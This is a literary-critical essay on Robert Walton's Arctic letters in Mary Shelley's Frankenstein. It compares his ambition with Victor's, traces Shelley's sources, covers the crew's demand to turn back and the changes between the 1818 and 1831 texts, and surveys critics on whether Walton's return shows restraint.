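# Robert Walton's Arctic voyage in Frankenstein as a story of ambition and turning back

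## Walton's letters and how his ambition mirrors Victor's

Mary Shelley's 1818 novel *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus* tells the story of Victor Frankenstein, a scientist who makes a living being, within the letters of Robert Walton, an explorer sailing for the North Pole. Walton is much less famous than Victor, although his letters open and close the book and he writes down everything in between. Critics call a story that encloses another in this way a frame narrative. Shelley published the first edition anonymously in three volumes (the 1818 text, and the source of the quotations below). She changed Walton's letters in her revised edition of 1831 (the 1831 text).

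Victor, a student from Geneva at the university of Ingolstadt, discovers how to give life to dead matter. He builds a man about eight feet tall and runs away in horror the night it comes to life. Shelley never names this being, whom critics call the Creature. He learns to speak and read by secretly watching a family, who drive him off when they see him. He kills Victor's small brother William, and a court hangs the Frankensteins' servant Justine for the murder. He then asks Victor for a companion of his own kind. Victor agrees, but changes his mind and destroys the unfinished female. In revenge the Creature murders Victor's friend Henry Clerval and Victor's bride Elizabeth, and Victor's father dies of grief. Victor hunts the Creature north onto the Arctic ice, where Walton's ship picks him up half dead, and he tells Walton his story. Ice closes round the ship, the crew demand that Walton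 turn south if it ever frees them, and he agrees. Victor dies on board. The Creature mourns over the body, tells Walton that he will burn himself on a pyre in the far north, and disappears into the dark on a raft of ice.

The novel has three narrators, one inside another. Walton writes to his sister, Margaret Saville, in England. Victor tells Walton his story aboard ship over about a week, and each night Walton writes down what he heard that day, "as nearly as possible in his own words". Victor's story includes the Creature's account of his own life, which the Creature gave him on the Mer de Glace, a glacier below Mont Blanc. Margaret therefore receives this account at third hand, and it depends on the memory of Victor, the man who most wants the Creature dead. Victor also asks to see Walton's notes and corrects them, chiefly to put more "life and spirit" into his conversations with the Creature.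 Walton hears the Creature for himself only once, after Victor's death. Margaret never replies in the book, and Walton doubts that his last letters will reach her.

### The four opening letters

Walton writes Letter I from St Petersburg on 11 December of an unnamed year in the 1700s. He grew up with little schooling and an uncle's library that held only histories of voyages. His dying father had forbidden the uncle to let him go to sea. Later he discovered the poets, spent a year trying to be one, and failed. Then a cousin died and left him the fortune that pays for the ship and crew. Romantic Circles, a scholarly website on the literature of the period, has a note on how easily a reader can miss this death.

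Six years before his first letter, Walton decided to go to the North Pole and began to train. He sailed with whalers in the North Sea, voluntarily endured cold, hunger and lack of sleep, worked harder than the common sailors by day, and studied mathematics, medicine and physical science by night. He twice hired himself out as under-mate on a Greenland whaler, and the captain begged him to stay as second in command. He is a serious, competent seaman whose weakness is his unrealistic idea of the pole.

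Walton expects no ice at the North Pole. He tells Margaret that the sun never sets there, that "snow and frost are banished", and that a calm sea may carry him to a land more beautiful than any yet found. He believes in the open polar sea, an old and false theory that the ocean around the pole is free of ice. The historian Janice Cavell (2017), in *The Sea of Ice and the Icy Sea*, traces it to Robert Thorne, a Bristol merchant in the reign of Henry VIII. There were real arguments for the theory. A polar summer has no night in which the air can cool. Spitsbergen, far to the north of Norway, turned out to be milder than its latitude suggested, and whalers told of ships that had found open water within a few degrees of the pole. But expeditions had tried the route and failed, including John Wood's in 1676 and Constantine Phipps's in 1773, which both met heavy ice. Believers answered that Wood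 and Phipps had picked bad years. That answer could explain away almost any failed voyage, so a boy raised on books about voyages could go on believing the theory into his late twenties.

Walton bases his belief in an ice-free pole on earlier explorers, asking leave to put "some trust in preceding navigators". He also half admits that the belief is a matter of temperament. He has tried to think of the pole as frozen and cannot, because "it ever presents itself to my imagination as the region of beauty and delight". He argues that even if his conjectures are false, he may still find a short passage to the Pacific or learn the secret of the magnet. This holds if he is wrong only about the beautiful land, but if the sea itself is frozen, a ship cannot get near enough to do either.

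By Letter II, dated 28 March, Walton is in Archangel, a port in northern Russia, where he has hired a ship and is still gathering a crew. He is twenty-eight and self-taught, and calls himself "more illiterate than many school-boys of fifteen". He has no friend, and wants one who shares his tastes, "to approve or amend my plans", and who cares for him enough to try to "regulate my mind". He describes two of his officers, a lieutenant "madly desirous of glory" and a ship's master so gentle that he will not hunt, but decides that neither can be that friend. He says his resolutions are "as fixed as fate", but also promises to do nothing rash when other people's safety depends on him.

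He closes by joking that he is going to "the land of mist and snow", "but I shall kill no albatross". Both phrases allude to Samuel Taylor Coleridge's poem "The Rime of the Ancient Mariner" (1798), in which a sailor shoots an albatross for no reason, his shipmates die of thirst, and he must spend his life telling strangers what he did. Walton only means to reassure Margaret. But in the poem the crew die for what one man does, and men will die on Walton's voyage too. The joke is also slightly anachronistic. A note to the novel's first letter in Marymount University's annotated edition dates the opening to 1796, two years before Coleridge published the poem.

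In Letter III, dated 7 July, Walton writes a few hurried lines to send home on a merchant ship. He reports that he has reached "a very high latitude" and that sheets of ice keep floating past, and he promises to be "cool, persevering, and prudent".

In Letter IV, which begins on 5 August, Walton reports that ice had shut the ship in on 31 July. When the fog lifted, the men saw plains of ice that "seemed to have no end". Walton never remarks that this contradicts his belief in a calm, warm sea, an omission Cavell finds strange. His attention had turned to a gigantic figure driving a dog sledge north, half a mile away. That night the ice broke up. In the morning the sailors found a second sledge on a drifting floe, with one living dog and a starving European. This was Victor, who agreed to come aboard only after Walton told him the ship was bound for the northern pole.

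Walton nurses Victor and within days loves him "as a brother". He seems to have found the friend he wished for in Letter II, but when he explains his project, Victor does nothing to regulate his mind. Victor first helps him get further north, having "suggested several alterations in my plan" that Walton expects to find very useful. He does not compare himself with Walton until 18 August, when he says, "You seek for knowledge and wisdom, as I once did". He hopes that Walton's wishes will not become "a serpent to sting you", but says he does not know whether his story will be of any use. In the 1831 edition, Shelley made him surer of its moral. Cavell concludes that in the 1818 text Victor does not offer his story as a warning. That is right about this opening speech but too strong for the whole narrative, because when Victor reaches his great discovery he breaks off to tell Walton, "Learn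 from me, if not by my precepts, at least by my example".

### Walton and Victor side by side

Victor sees the likeness early, and Shelley develops it in detail. Both men formed their ambitions alone, from old books. Walton writes of his uncle's books about voyages, "These volumes were my study day and night". Victor, at thirteen, picked up a volume of Cornelius Agrippa, a Renaissance writer on magic, went on to the alchemists, and thought their works "treasures known to few beside myself". Both men's books were wrong. Walton still trusts his at twenty-eight, but Victor lost faith in his at fifteen, when his father explained electricity to him after a lightning strike, and his professors later taught him real chemistry.

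Walton and Victor both had fathers who disapproved of their interests. Walton's father left a "dying injunction" against a life at sea, and Victor's glanced at the title page of his Agrippa and called it "sad trash". The parallel is loose, since Walton's father forbade a career and Victor's only dismissed a book, but neither is recorded as giving a reason, and neither deterred his son. Victor says that a proper explanation would have made him throw Agrippa aside and might have spared him everything that followed.

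Each also believes that he is working for humanity. Walton speaks of "the inestimable benefit which I shall confer on all mankind". Victor as a boy wanted to "banish disease from the human frame", and as a student to "pour a torrent of light into our dark world". There is no reason to think either man insincere, but the order in which Walton gives his motives matters. He starts with the wonders of the pole and his own "ardent curiosity", which he calls his enticements, and only then gives the benefit to mankind, as the argument his sister "cannot contest". Victor also thinks of what he would gain, imagining that a new species "would bless me as its creator and source".

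Walton and Victor both value glory above wealth, and they say so in almost the same words. Walton writes that he could have lived in comfort, "but I preferred glory to every enticement that wealth placed in my path". Victor, dreaming of the elixir of life, reflects that "wealth was an inferior object; but what glory would attend the discovery". Both present their indifference to money as proof of a high mind.

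Walton and Victor are hardest to compare in how their ambition harms other people. Victor knew that his long silence was distressing his family, "but I could not tear my thoughts from my employment". Walton treats his sister Margaret's worry more lightly, telling her, "If I fail, you will see me again soon, or never", though unlike Victor he twice promises caution. Then on 5 September, with the ship trapped again, he mentions that "many of my unfortunate comrades have already found a grave", and moves on. He expresses no guilt in the 1818 text, as a Romantic Circles note on this line points out. The note adds that his voyage has apparently killed more people than the whole feud between Victor and the Creature, but that is a guess, because the novel gives no count.

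The differences between Walton and Victor matter as much as the similarities. Victor worked in "a solitary chamber, or rather cell" at the top of a house, and nobody knew enough about his work to object. Walton needs a crew to sail his ship, and they can see the danger and refuse to go on.

Walton also keeps writing to his sister Margaret, even when no ship can carry the letter. Victor stopped writing home, although his father had warned him that he would take any gap in his letters as proof that he was neglecting his other duties. Romantic Circles reads Walton's warm farewell in Letter I as evidence of how much he needs Margaret. According to Ohio State University's *Frankenstein*, an online teaching edition, critics have noticed that Margaret shares the initials M.W.S. with Mary Shelley. Shelley may have intended this as a kind of signature, or it may be a coincidence.

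Unlike Victor, Walton does not achieve his goal. Victor's misery begins the night he brings the Creature to life. Walton reaches a high latitude but discovers nothing, so nobody can say what reaching the pole would have done to him or to anyone else. The two men have similar characters and hopes, but this does not show that the pole was as dangerous a goal as the Creature.

### How Shelley made the frame

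Walton's letters were not in the first draft. Mary Shelley began the story near Geneva in June 1816, when Lord Byron proposed that his guests each write a ghost story. By her own account in 1831, she started with the words "It was on a dreary night of November", which in the 1818 text open Chapter IV, where the Creature comes to life. The poet Percy Shelley, whom she married in December 1816, urged her to make the tale longer. The Shelley-Godwin Archive's *Frankenstein Chronology*, which uses her journal to trace the book's growth, places the drafting of Walton's letters in the second half of October 1816. Between mid-October and mid-November she was also reading about Russia and the sea, including works by Holcroft, Anson and Ides and some she lists only as "old voyages".

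Cavell tries to identify those old voyages, starting with William Scoresby, a whaling captain and scientist. In March 1815 he told an Edinburgh society that the polar sea was frozen and that the way to reach the pole was by sledge from Spitsbergen. Scoresby did not print the lecture until 1818, but newspapers and journals reported it at once, and Shelley had spent much of 1812 to 1814 in the whaling port of Dundee. The reports repeated Scoresby's example of Alexei Markoff, a Russian who had reportedly driven a dog sledge nearly 400 miles north from Siberia over the ice in 1715. These accounts provide a model for the Creature's journey, and perhaps for Walton, who learns his trade on whalers.

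Anyone curious about Markoff would have gone to Gerhard Friedrich Müller's history of Russian voyages, available in English since 1761. Müller thought the sea near the pole was solid ice. He also lists the officers who served under the explorer Vitus Bering. The only Englishman among them was William Walton, whose ship was called the *Hope*. Daines Barrington's *The Probability of Reaching the North Pole Discussed* (1775) collects the sailors' stories that Robert Walton seems to rely on, and tells of a captain who gave up a chance at the pole because his crew were afraid. Like Letter I, John Wood's account of his 1676 voyage combines the idea that the never-setting sun ought to warm the pole with a wish to study magnetism there.

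The case is circumstantial, as Cavell acknowledges. Shelley's journal does not name the old voyages, and no draft of the opening letters survives. If she drafted the letters in October, anything she read in November could have entered only through revision. The Shelley-Godwin Archive suggests that the reading may have led her to rewrite the opening and discard the first forty pages of her notebook, which are now missing. Of the individual matches, Wood's is the most persuasive because two distinctive ideas appear together. The surname is weaker evidence because Walton is a common English name.

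Coleridge's influence is easier to trace. Shelley had heard him recite the "Ancient Mariner" when she was a child, and Victor quotes it on the morning after he abandons the Creature. The poem also offered a way to give Victor a listener. Its guilty Mariner stops a guest on his way to a wedding and tells him his terrible story. Cavell suggests that Walton is Victor's wedding guest, and that Shelley chose the Arctic because it repeats, on a larger scale, the glacier where Victor and the Creature meet. Shelley had seen that glacier, the Mer de Glace, in July 1816. Other critics think she also meant to attack the Admiralty's polar expeditions.

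## The decision to turn back in the 1818 and 1831 texts

Walton resumes his own letters on 26 August, when Victor has finished his story, and adds entries on 2, 5, 7 and 12 September. The dates and wording of the 1818 text do not fit very well with the idea that Walton simply learns from Victor's story and goes home.

### The ice and the sailors' demand

On 26 August Walton tells Margaret that the story has curdled his blood. He believes it, mainly because Victor has shown him letters that support it and because he saw the Creature himself from the ship. He has sometimes tried to find out how Victor made the Creature. Victor replied, "Are you mad, my friend?" and told him to "learn my miseries, and do not seek to increase your own". Walton does not explain why he wanted to know. He may simply have been curious, but it was an odd thing to ask after a week of hearing about the harm that knowledge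 had done. He spends most of the entry praising Victor, whom he finds "noble and godlike in ruin", and says nothing about changing his plans.

By 2 September mountains of ice surround the ship and threaten to crush it. Walton writes that the "brave fellows, whom I have persuaded to be my companions" look to him for help he cannot give. He keeps his own courage. If he dies, he will "repeat the lessons of my Seneca", the Roman Stoic philosopher, and he worries more about Margaret, who would wait for years without news. Victor cheers everyone up, and while he speaks the sailors believe that the mountains of ice are "mole-hills, which will vanish before the resolutions of man". The effect wears off, and each day the ship stays trapped frightens them more. Walton writes, "I almost dread a mutiny caused by this despair."

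Walton had some reason to fear a mutiny. Romantic Circles points out that Henry Hudson's crew mutinied in the north in 1611 and that he died as a result. By 5 September, the cold is "excessive" and many of Walton's crew are dead. Half a dozen sailors ask to come into the cabin, where Walton is sitting with Victor. Their leader explains that the other sailors chose them to bring Walton a demand that "in justice" he could not refuse. This is not a mutiny, since they make no threats and do not ask to take over the ship.

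The men demand only "a solemn promise" that Walton will steer south immediately if the ice frees the ship. The ship cannot turn at this point, and they think they will probably never get out of the ice. But Walton reports their fear that, if they do, he will be "rash enough to continue" his voyage and "lead them into fresh dangers".

The men have good reason to ask for the promise while the ship is still stuck. Walton gives up little by agreeing then, whereas in open water he could hope to reach the pole again and the worst danger would be behind him. They are also right to suspect that he would sail on. He admits to Margaret that he had not "yet conceived the idea of returning, if set free", ten days after telling her that he had heard the whole of Victor's story.

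Cavell suggests that the scene may be modelled on a captain in Daines Barrington's book, whom Barrington names as James Wilson, who gave up a chance at the pole because his crew were afraid. The likeness is loose. Barrington believed that ships could reach the pole, and the crew's fear helped to explain why Wilson's ship had not. Shelley's sailors are surrounded by ice and have watched their companions die, so their fear is much harder to dismiss.

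### Victor's speech to the sailors

Victor, who had seemed barely strong enough to listen, answers the men before Walton can. He asks them, "Are you then so easily turned from your design?" and reminds them that they called the expedition glorious. He says it was glorious because it was dangerous, and that they were to be "hailed as the benefactors of your species". If they give up, people will remember them as poor souls who "were chilly, and returned to their warm fire-sides". He urges them to "be men, or be more than men", and tells them that the ice "cannot withstand you, if you say that it shall not".

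Victor's speech is stirring, but much of it is false. He calls the crew's situation "the first imagination of danger", then the first great trial of their courage, without mentioning the sailors who have already died. He also claims that their resolve can overcome the ice, which it cannot. Apart from Victor's own question, nothing in the letters suggests that the sailors came for glory, and Walton writes later that day that they are "unsupported by ideas of glory and honour".

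Victor is also still hunting the Creature, a reason for going north that he does not mention to the men. Shelley does not say that this is why he speaks up. But when he learns six days later that Walton is going south, he tries to leap out of bed and continue the hunt alone.

Walton's charge of cowardice is unfair to the crew on his own evidence. Romantic Circles notes that in Letter II he called his hired men "certainly possessed of dauntless courage". He may have misjudged them, or the ordeal may have worn them down. Romantic Circles also suggests that he may be mistaking caution for fear. He had twice promised his sister Margaret to do nothing rash, and the crew "may simply be holding him to that promise". They cannot have known what he wrote to her, but they are asking for the prudence he told her he had. This explanation fits the scene best, because the men have chosen delegates and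 are thinking ahead to a danger that has not yet arisen, which people in a panic don't usually do.

### Walton's reasons

Victor's speech leaves the sailors moved and unable to reply. Walton sends them away to think about it, telling them that he will not take them further north "if they strenuously desired the contrary", but that he hopes "their courage would return". He has accepted that they can stop the voyage, although he has not given the promise they asked for. He writes to Margaret that he would "rather die, than return shamefully,—my purpose unfulfilled".

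The entry for 7 September is only three sentences long and begins, "The die is cast; I have consented to return, if we are not destroyed." Walton does not describe how he consented or what the men said to him, so readers have to look for his reasons in what he wrote before and after.

When the men make their demand on 5 September, Walton asks himself, "could I, in justice, or even in possibility, refuse"? If the demand is just, he ought to agree to it even if he could force the crew to go on. But he may have to agree even if the men are wrong, because he cannot sail the ship without them. He gives Victor a similar pair of reasons on 11 September: "I cannot withstand their demands. I cannot lead them unwillingly to danger." The first sentence is about the crew's power over him. The second sounds more like conscience, although "cannot" leaves some doubt.

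Fear of mutiny probably explains the talk of what is possible. Cavell writes at one point that Walton must turn back to avoid a mutiny. That is a fair inference from the entry of 2 September, but Walton never gives it as his reason. It is unclear from his words whether he would have turned back if the crew had pleaded with him but had no means of stopping him. His offer not to take them north against their strong wishes suggests that he would. His remark that he would rather die than return is weaker evidence against this than it looks, because a man may be willing to die for a purpose without being willing to force others to die for it.

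His complaints are much less ambiguous. On 7 September he writes that his hopes are "blasted by cowardice and indecision", and that he lacks the philosophy "to bear this injustice with patience". Two days earlier he had thought that justice might require him to agree, but now he thinks the injustice is being done to him. The cowardice must be the crew's, and the indecision may be theirs too, though Walton was the one who hesitated. On 12 September he mentions his lost hopes before his lost friend: "I have lost my hopes of utility and glory;—I have lost my friend".

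Walton listens to his men and agrees to turn back while Victor is telling them to go on, but he takes the decision as a defeat. In the 1818 text, he never writes that the voyage was a mistake, that too many men had died, or that Victor's story had changed his mind.

The ice began to move on 9 September, two days after Walton agreed to turn back, and by the 11th there was a clear passage south. The first edition has "September 19th" instead of the 9th, as does Ohio State University's *Volume 3*, an online text of the novel's last part. This must be a misprint, since Walton is writing on the 12th. The University of Pennsylvania's comparison of the versions gives the 9th for both the manuscript and the 1831 text. Walton also reports that the ice "was driven with force towards the north" as the passage south opened, so he apparently never had to choose between his promise and an open route to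 the pole.

### Victor's dying advice

The sailors cheer when they see the open water, and the noise wakes Victor. Walton tells him that they are going home. Victor does not call anyone a coward this time. He answers, "Do so, if you will; but I will not," and says that heaven has given him his purpose. He tries to get up but falls back and faints, and the surgeon tells Walton that Victor has only hours to live.

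When Victor can speak again, he says he has been examining his past conduct and does not "find it blameable". He argues that he made the Creature "in a fit of enthusiastic madness" and owed him happiness, but owed more to humanity, so he was right to refuse him a companion. He still thinks the Creature should die and asks Walton to kill him. Then he partly takes back the request too, since he "may still be misled by passion".

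In the farewell that follows, Victor tells Walton to "seek happiness in tranquillity, and avoid ambition," even "the apparently innocent one of distinguishing yourself in science and discoveries". People who quote the advice often stop there, but Victor questions it in his last words: "Yet why do I say this? I have myself been blasted in these hopes ..."

The final sentence softens Victor's warning and also weakens his reason for giving it. He tells Walton to avoid ambition because of what it did to him, but he now sees that one man's ruin does not prove that the next man will be ruined. That is reasonable, but "another may succeed" implies that Victor failed to get what he wanted, when in fact he did make a living being. The disaster came after he succeeded, and began when he ran away from what he had made. Someone who took the phrase as encouragement would still not have learned what went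 wrong.

Victor's view of ambition changes little between the speech to the sailors on 5 September and this advice, which he gives within about a week. On 26 August Walton reported him as saying that he could still live for a "high undertaking or design, fraught with extensive utility to my fellow-creatures". Victor goes on admiring great undertakings almost without a break, and his warning against them lasts for one sentence. He is also very weak, and says that approaching death has disturbed his judgment. His condition might explain either the warning or its withdrawal, so it is not a good reason to trust one and discard the other.

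The advice comes too late to influence Walton's decision. He had agreed to turn back days before, and the way south was already open. He does not discuss the advice afterwards. He asks Margaret "what comment can I make" on the death of "this glorious spirit", and hopes to find consolation in England.

Walton is still writing at midnight when he hears a voice from the cabin where Victor's body lies, and he finds the Creature leaning over the coffin. His first impulse is to kill the Creature, as Victor had asked, but "a mixture of curiosity and compassion" holds him back. Later he remembers Victor's warning about the Creature's eloquence and calls him a hypocrite, but still does not attack. Walton therefore abandons Victor's second cause, killing the Creature, without announcing a decision. The Creature plans to burn his own body at "the most northern extremity of the globe", which Walton has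 just given up trying to reach, so that nobody can learn from the remains how to make another. Walton watches him vanish and writes nothing more, so readers never find out what Walton thought of the voyage once he was safe.

### What Shelley changed in 1831

Most later readers met a somewhat different Walton from the one in the first edition of Shelley's novel, which ran to 500 copies. Henry Colburn and Richard Bentley published 4,020 copies of the revised edition on 31 October 1831, according to Robinson's *Introduction to The Frankenstein Notebooks* (1996). In a new introduction, Shelley wrote that she had "changed no portion of the story" and had mostly improved the style. Her claim is hard to accept, because James's *Frankenstein 1818 and 1831* (2018) lists 44 major changes, nine of them in Walton's letters. Eight of those nine come before Victor begins his story, so Shelley heavily revised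 Walton as he sets out but changed very little about him when he turns back.

In the 1831 text, Shelley added a passage to Letter II in which Walton traces his passion for the sea to Coleridge's "Ancient Mariner". "There is something at work in my soul which I do not understand," he writes, and his love of the marvellous "hurries me out of the common pathways of men". Walton already has reasons for going in the 1818 text, some of them bad, and the new passage adds a compulsion that he cannot explain. James reports the critic Anne Mellor's view that the Victor of 1831 is at the mercy of forces beyond his control, and the added lines make Walton more like him. A man in that state is hard to warn, so it matters more that his crew can stop him.

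Another addition to Letter II has the opposite effect. Walton now has "an intense distaste to the usual brutality exercised on board ship", which he credits to Margaret's part in bringing him up. This prepares for his later behaviour, since a captain who hates brutality is unlikely to force frightened men to go north.

In the 1831 text, Letter III ends with a boast. Immediately after promising to be prudent, Walton calls the sea "untamed yet obedient" and asks, "What can stop the determined heart and resolved will of man?" Ice stops his ship within the month. Shelley left Victor's speech to the sailors as it was, but when Victor tells the men that ice cannot resist them, he now repeats a belief that Walton has already put in a letter home.

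The largest change to Walton comes in Letter IV. In the 1818 text he explains his project and Victor suggests improvements to it. In 1831 he gets carried away and declares that "one man's life or death were but a small price to pay" for the knowledge he seeks and for "dominion" over nature. It is unclear whose life he means. In a note on the annotation website Hypothesis, the *Frankenstein Variorum*, a digital comparison of the novel's versions, interprets the line as a willingness to sacrifice another human being. Cavell interprets it as an offer of his own life. The previous sentence supports her reading, because Walton says there that he would gladly give up his fortune and his existence. But the phrase could also refer to a sailor, and sailors die on the voyage while Walton survives.

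Victor bursts into tears at this. "Unhappy man! Do you share my madness?" he cries, and promises that his story will make Walton "dash the cup from your lips". Here, for the first time, he tells his story in order to stop Walton. A little later he is more cautious, saying that Walton may find "an apt moral" in the story, which could guide him if he succeeds and comfort him if he fails. Since this moral would be useful even after success, it is not an instruction to give up. Even in the 1831 text, then, Victor offers two different lessons before he begins his story, and does not say exactly what the second one is.

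In the 1831 text, Shelley made one major change to the closing letters. She cut Walton's line about Seneca and dying "with a good heart" from the entry for 2 September. Walton instead writes how terrible it is to think that "the lives of all these men are endangered through me", and adds, "If we are lost, my mad schemes are the cause." His concern shifts from dying well to his responsibility for the crew. Romantic Circles connects "mad" with Victor's earlier question, "Are you mad, my friend?", and suggests that madness in this novel means cutting oneself off from other people and from what one owes them. On that view, Walton has begun to recover before the sailors come to his cabin. The change supports the idea that he turns back out of conscience much better than anything in the 1818 text does.

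But Shelley left the next entries almost unchanged. In the 1831 text, Walton blames his mad schemes, yet three days later he still has not thought of going home if the ice frees the ship. He would rather die than return in shame, and on 7 September he complains of cowardice and injustice. Victor still urges the sailors on, finds nothing to blame in his own conduct, and ends with the thought that another may succeed.

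Chris Baldick, as James summarises him, thinks Shelley's revisions stressed the likeness between Walton and Victor to make the whole book a cautionary tale. This reading fits the opening letters. Cavell suggests that the new warnings may instead expose Victor, who forgets his own moral by September, and so make Walton look better beside him, which fits the closing letters. Possibly Shelley just didn't go back to make the end agree with her changes, which she said were almost all at the beginning of the first volume.

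## Critics on whether Walton's return teaches restraint

### The first readers

In 1818, at least two reviewers remarked on Walton's voyage, and both made light of it. The *British Critic* called his letters a "sort of introduction" otherwise unconnected to the main story, and joked that "an anticipation of the last number of the Quarterly Review" must have fired Walton's imagination. The novel had come out before that issue of the *Quarterly*, which carried an article by John Barrow, second secretary of the Admiralty, which ran the navy. Barrow was promoting a voyage to the North Pole and, like Walton, believed that the sea there was open.

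John Wilson Croker, who worked with Barrow at the Admiralty, reviewed the novel in the *Quarterly*. He thought it unfortunate that its author wrote before the magazine had "enlightened mankind on the real state of the North Pole". Cavell suggests that he was objecting to Walton's hope of finding land at the pole, because Barrow held that ice would collect around any land and that the pole must lie in deep ocean. So Croker's complaint was about geography, and he can hardly have thought it foolish to sail for the pole, since his own department had just sent ships there.

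Percy Shelley wrote a review in 1817 to promote his wife's book and counter the hostile notices he expected. It did not appear until November 1832, ten years after his death, when his cousin Thomas Medwin gave it to the *Athenaeum*. Percy gives the novel's moral as "Treat a person ill, and he will become wicked." That lesson applies to the people who reject the Creature, not to Walton's voyage toward the pole or his decision to turn back. The review was promotional, and Percy's wife may not have agreed with him about the moral. But he had helped to revise the manuscript, and he did not choose ambition as the main theme.

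Percy also wrote the preface to the 1818 text, which gives the restraint reading a little more support. He names "the amiableness of domestic affection" among the things the novel is meant to show, and Walton does go home to a sister he loves. But Percy also tells readers not to infer anything "prejudicing any philosophical doctrine of whatever kind", which weakens the case for reading the book as a warning against science.

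For most of the twentieth century, critics gave the Arctic setting little more than a passing mention. Cavell lists four major studies from 1973 to 1989 that do this. Anne Mellor, who wrote one of them, thought Walton's mission was the only part of the story that Shelley drew from her intellect rather than her own psychology. Critics in those years did discuss Walton himself, as Victor's double and listener.

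### The case for the restraint reading

Levine (1973), in *Frankenstein and the Tradition of Realism*, observes that English novels are usually hard on characters with great ambitions and kind to those who settle for ordinary lives. He calls Walton "an incipient Frankenstein", who wants glory, puts other people at risk and is desperately lonely. Victor tells him his story partly to save him from the same fate. Walton learns that "he must sacrifice his ambition to others" and that he must refuse to carry out Victor's revenge. He can then go back to Margaret, whom Levine describes as his only link with the human community.

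Levine quotes a modern edition of the 1831 text, the only version in which Victor begins his story to stop Walton, so this step of the argument is weaker for the first edition. Walton does not say in either version that he has learned to put others before his ambition; Levine infers the lesson from what Walton does.

Levine does not think this lesson sums up the novel. He calls Victor's dying advice "a masterpiece of doubt" and argues that Shelley never resolves the conflict between ambition and a quiet life. He also thinks Victor's worst fault was refusing to take responsibility for the Creature, rather than making him. If so, the lesson for Victor was to look after the Creature, and the connection to Walton's return is less obvious. The closest parallel is probably Walton's duty to the sailors he has taken into the ice, which he meets by taking them home.

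Poovey (1980), in *My Hideous Progeny*, makes a stronger case for Walton, based on Mary Shelley's own life. Shelley was the daughter of two notorious radicals and the wife of a third, and they encouraged her from her youth to seek fame as a writer, but she also wanted to be modest and devoted to her family. Poovey thinks this conflict made her ambivalent about self-assertion and led her to criticise the egotistic imagination, of which Victor is the main example.

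Poovey reads Walton as the alternative to Victor. In a passage that Cavell quotes, she writes that "his ability to elevate concern for others above selfish desire" is Shelley's most explicit criticism of Victor. Walton jokes in Letter II that he will kill no albatross, and Poovey thinks he keeps his word because, although he finds it "painful, even humiliating" to deny his ambition, he does not indulge it at other people's expense.

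Cavell agrees that Walton compares very favourably with Victor. She adds that Walton had to resist Victor's strong influence over him, since Victor wanted him to continue north and kill the Creature, and he did neither. But she says he bears some guilt for the men who had already died. Poovey's remark about the albatross is therefore fair only as a description of his last decision. He had been endangering his crew to pursue his ambition for weeks before they came to his cabin.

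A Romantic Circles note on the 1831 text offers a more tentative version of the same reading. In Letter IV, Walton abandons all caution and calls one man's life a small price, and a few weeks later Victor uses similar rhetoric on the sailors. The note says that Walton's "prudence and essential humanity return" at that point, perhaps because Victor's story has sobered him. But Walton's letter doesn't show him recognizing his own folly in Victor's speech. He admires the speech, and describes Victor as speaking with an eye "so full of lofty design and heroism" that nobody could wonder at its effect on the men.

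### The objection that the crew forced him

Walton's reluctance to turn back complicates any reading of him as a model of restraint. He agrees under pressure from his crew, then complains of their cowardice and of the injustice done to him. Levine concedes that he goes home "in bitterness and dejection". The Romantic Circles edition attributes his gloom at the end mainly to the expedition's failure, alongside the loss of his only deep friendship. It also notes his lack of guilt over the dead sailors, which counts against him, though less in the 1831 text, where he expresses remorse over his "mad schemes".

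The closing letters of the 1818 text are a serious problem for Poovey's wording. If elevating concern for others above selfish desire means caring more about the sailors than about the pole, the letters do not show Walton doing it. Benford (2010), in *Listen to my tale*, writes that Walton "appears to have much to learn" from the stories he hears on the ship. He does, but a passage where he says he has learned it is much harder to find.

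One reply is that an act can be right even if the person does it unwillingly. A man who repays a loan only because the lender is at his door has still paid what he owed. Walton's crew were in real danger and wanted to go home, and taking them was no less right because it disappointed him. Restraint may even require some reluctance, since Walton would have had nothing to restrain if he had stopped wanting to reach the pole. Poovey's reading is consistent with this, since she says the decision hurt him.

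But this reply shows only that the return was right, not how much credit Walton deserves for it. The man who repays his loan deserves less credit if he would have kept the money had nobody come to collect it. Walton deserves some, because he offered not to force the sailors north when Victor's speech had moved them and he might have used its effect to keep them going. But he had made no plan to turn back before they asked. He is a better example of accepting other people's limits than of setting his own.

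Walton's treatment of the Creature is better evidence that he can restrain himself. Victor has asked him to kill the Creature and he feels an impulse to do it, but he holds back without any sailors pressing him to. Levine is right to count this as part of what Walton learns. According to Romantic Circles, too, the scene shows how much he has learned from Victor's story, because he speaks to the Creature sternly but with compassion, as someone with a conscience and human obligations. If so, he probably learned this from the Creature's account of his life, which Victor repeated to him, since Victor's advice was to stab the Creature without listening to him.

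### How the nested narrators weaken the moral

Other critics doubt that readers should take a moral from any of the novel's narrators. Schug (1977), in *The Romantic Form of Mary Shelley's Frankenstein*, argues that none of the three is reliable, meaning that none speaks for the values of the whole book. Walton, Victor and the Creature each take a strong moral position that cannot account for what happened to the other two, so readers have to make the connections themselves.

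Schug is especially scornful of the "apt moral" that Victor promises Walton in the 1831 text. He calls it "no moral at all", because a moral that suits success and failure alike would only help Walton explain whatever had already happened. This is a good criticism of that sentence, but Victor's outburst about the cup shortly before is a clear enough warning, and Schug passes over it.

Schug thinks the novel favours sympathy and the suspension of moral judgment. In his view, a reader who condemns Victor and praises Walton for choosing correctly has judged both men too quickly. This disagreement with Poovey is deeper than the objection about the crew, because it would remain even if Walton had turned back gladly.

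In the essay *My Monster/My Self*, first published in 1982, Johnson (2015) points out that all three narrators are trying to persuade someone. Walton wants to assure his sister that he has not really left the path she would wish for him. The Creature's story persuades Victor to promise him a companion, and Victor ends his own story by asking Walton to kill the Creature.

Walton wants Margaret's approval, which is a reason to doubt him when he calls himself prudent, but also to believe his complaints in September. He could have pleased her by writing that he had thought of her and decided to come home, but he tells her he would rather die than return with his purpose unfulfilled.

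Beth Newman's essay *Narratives of Seduction and the Seductions of Narrative* (1986) is about this arrangement of stories within stories. According to the Crossref-it.info study guide *More on the three narrators*, she thinks readers should listen to the dialogue between the three narratives rather than look for one that is right. Mary Favret, who wrote about the novel's letters in 1987, found an "unsettling ambivalence" in the book. Cavell draws on both critics to argue that the structure undermines Victor's authority. Readers hear the Creature's version of events as well as Victor's, and the contrast exposes Victor's egotism and self-deception.

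In *Framing the Frame*, O'Dea (2003) argues that each act of narration in the novel depends on an earlier one and is shaped by it, and calls the result an "ambiguously authoritative artifact". Romantic Circles gives a concrete example in its note on Victor's corrections to Walton's notes. Readers learn only near the end that two people have edited the story, and they cannot tell what Victor added or changed.

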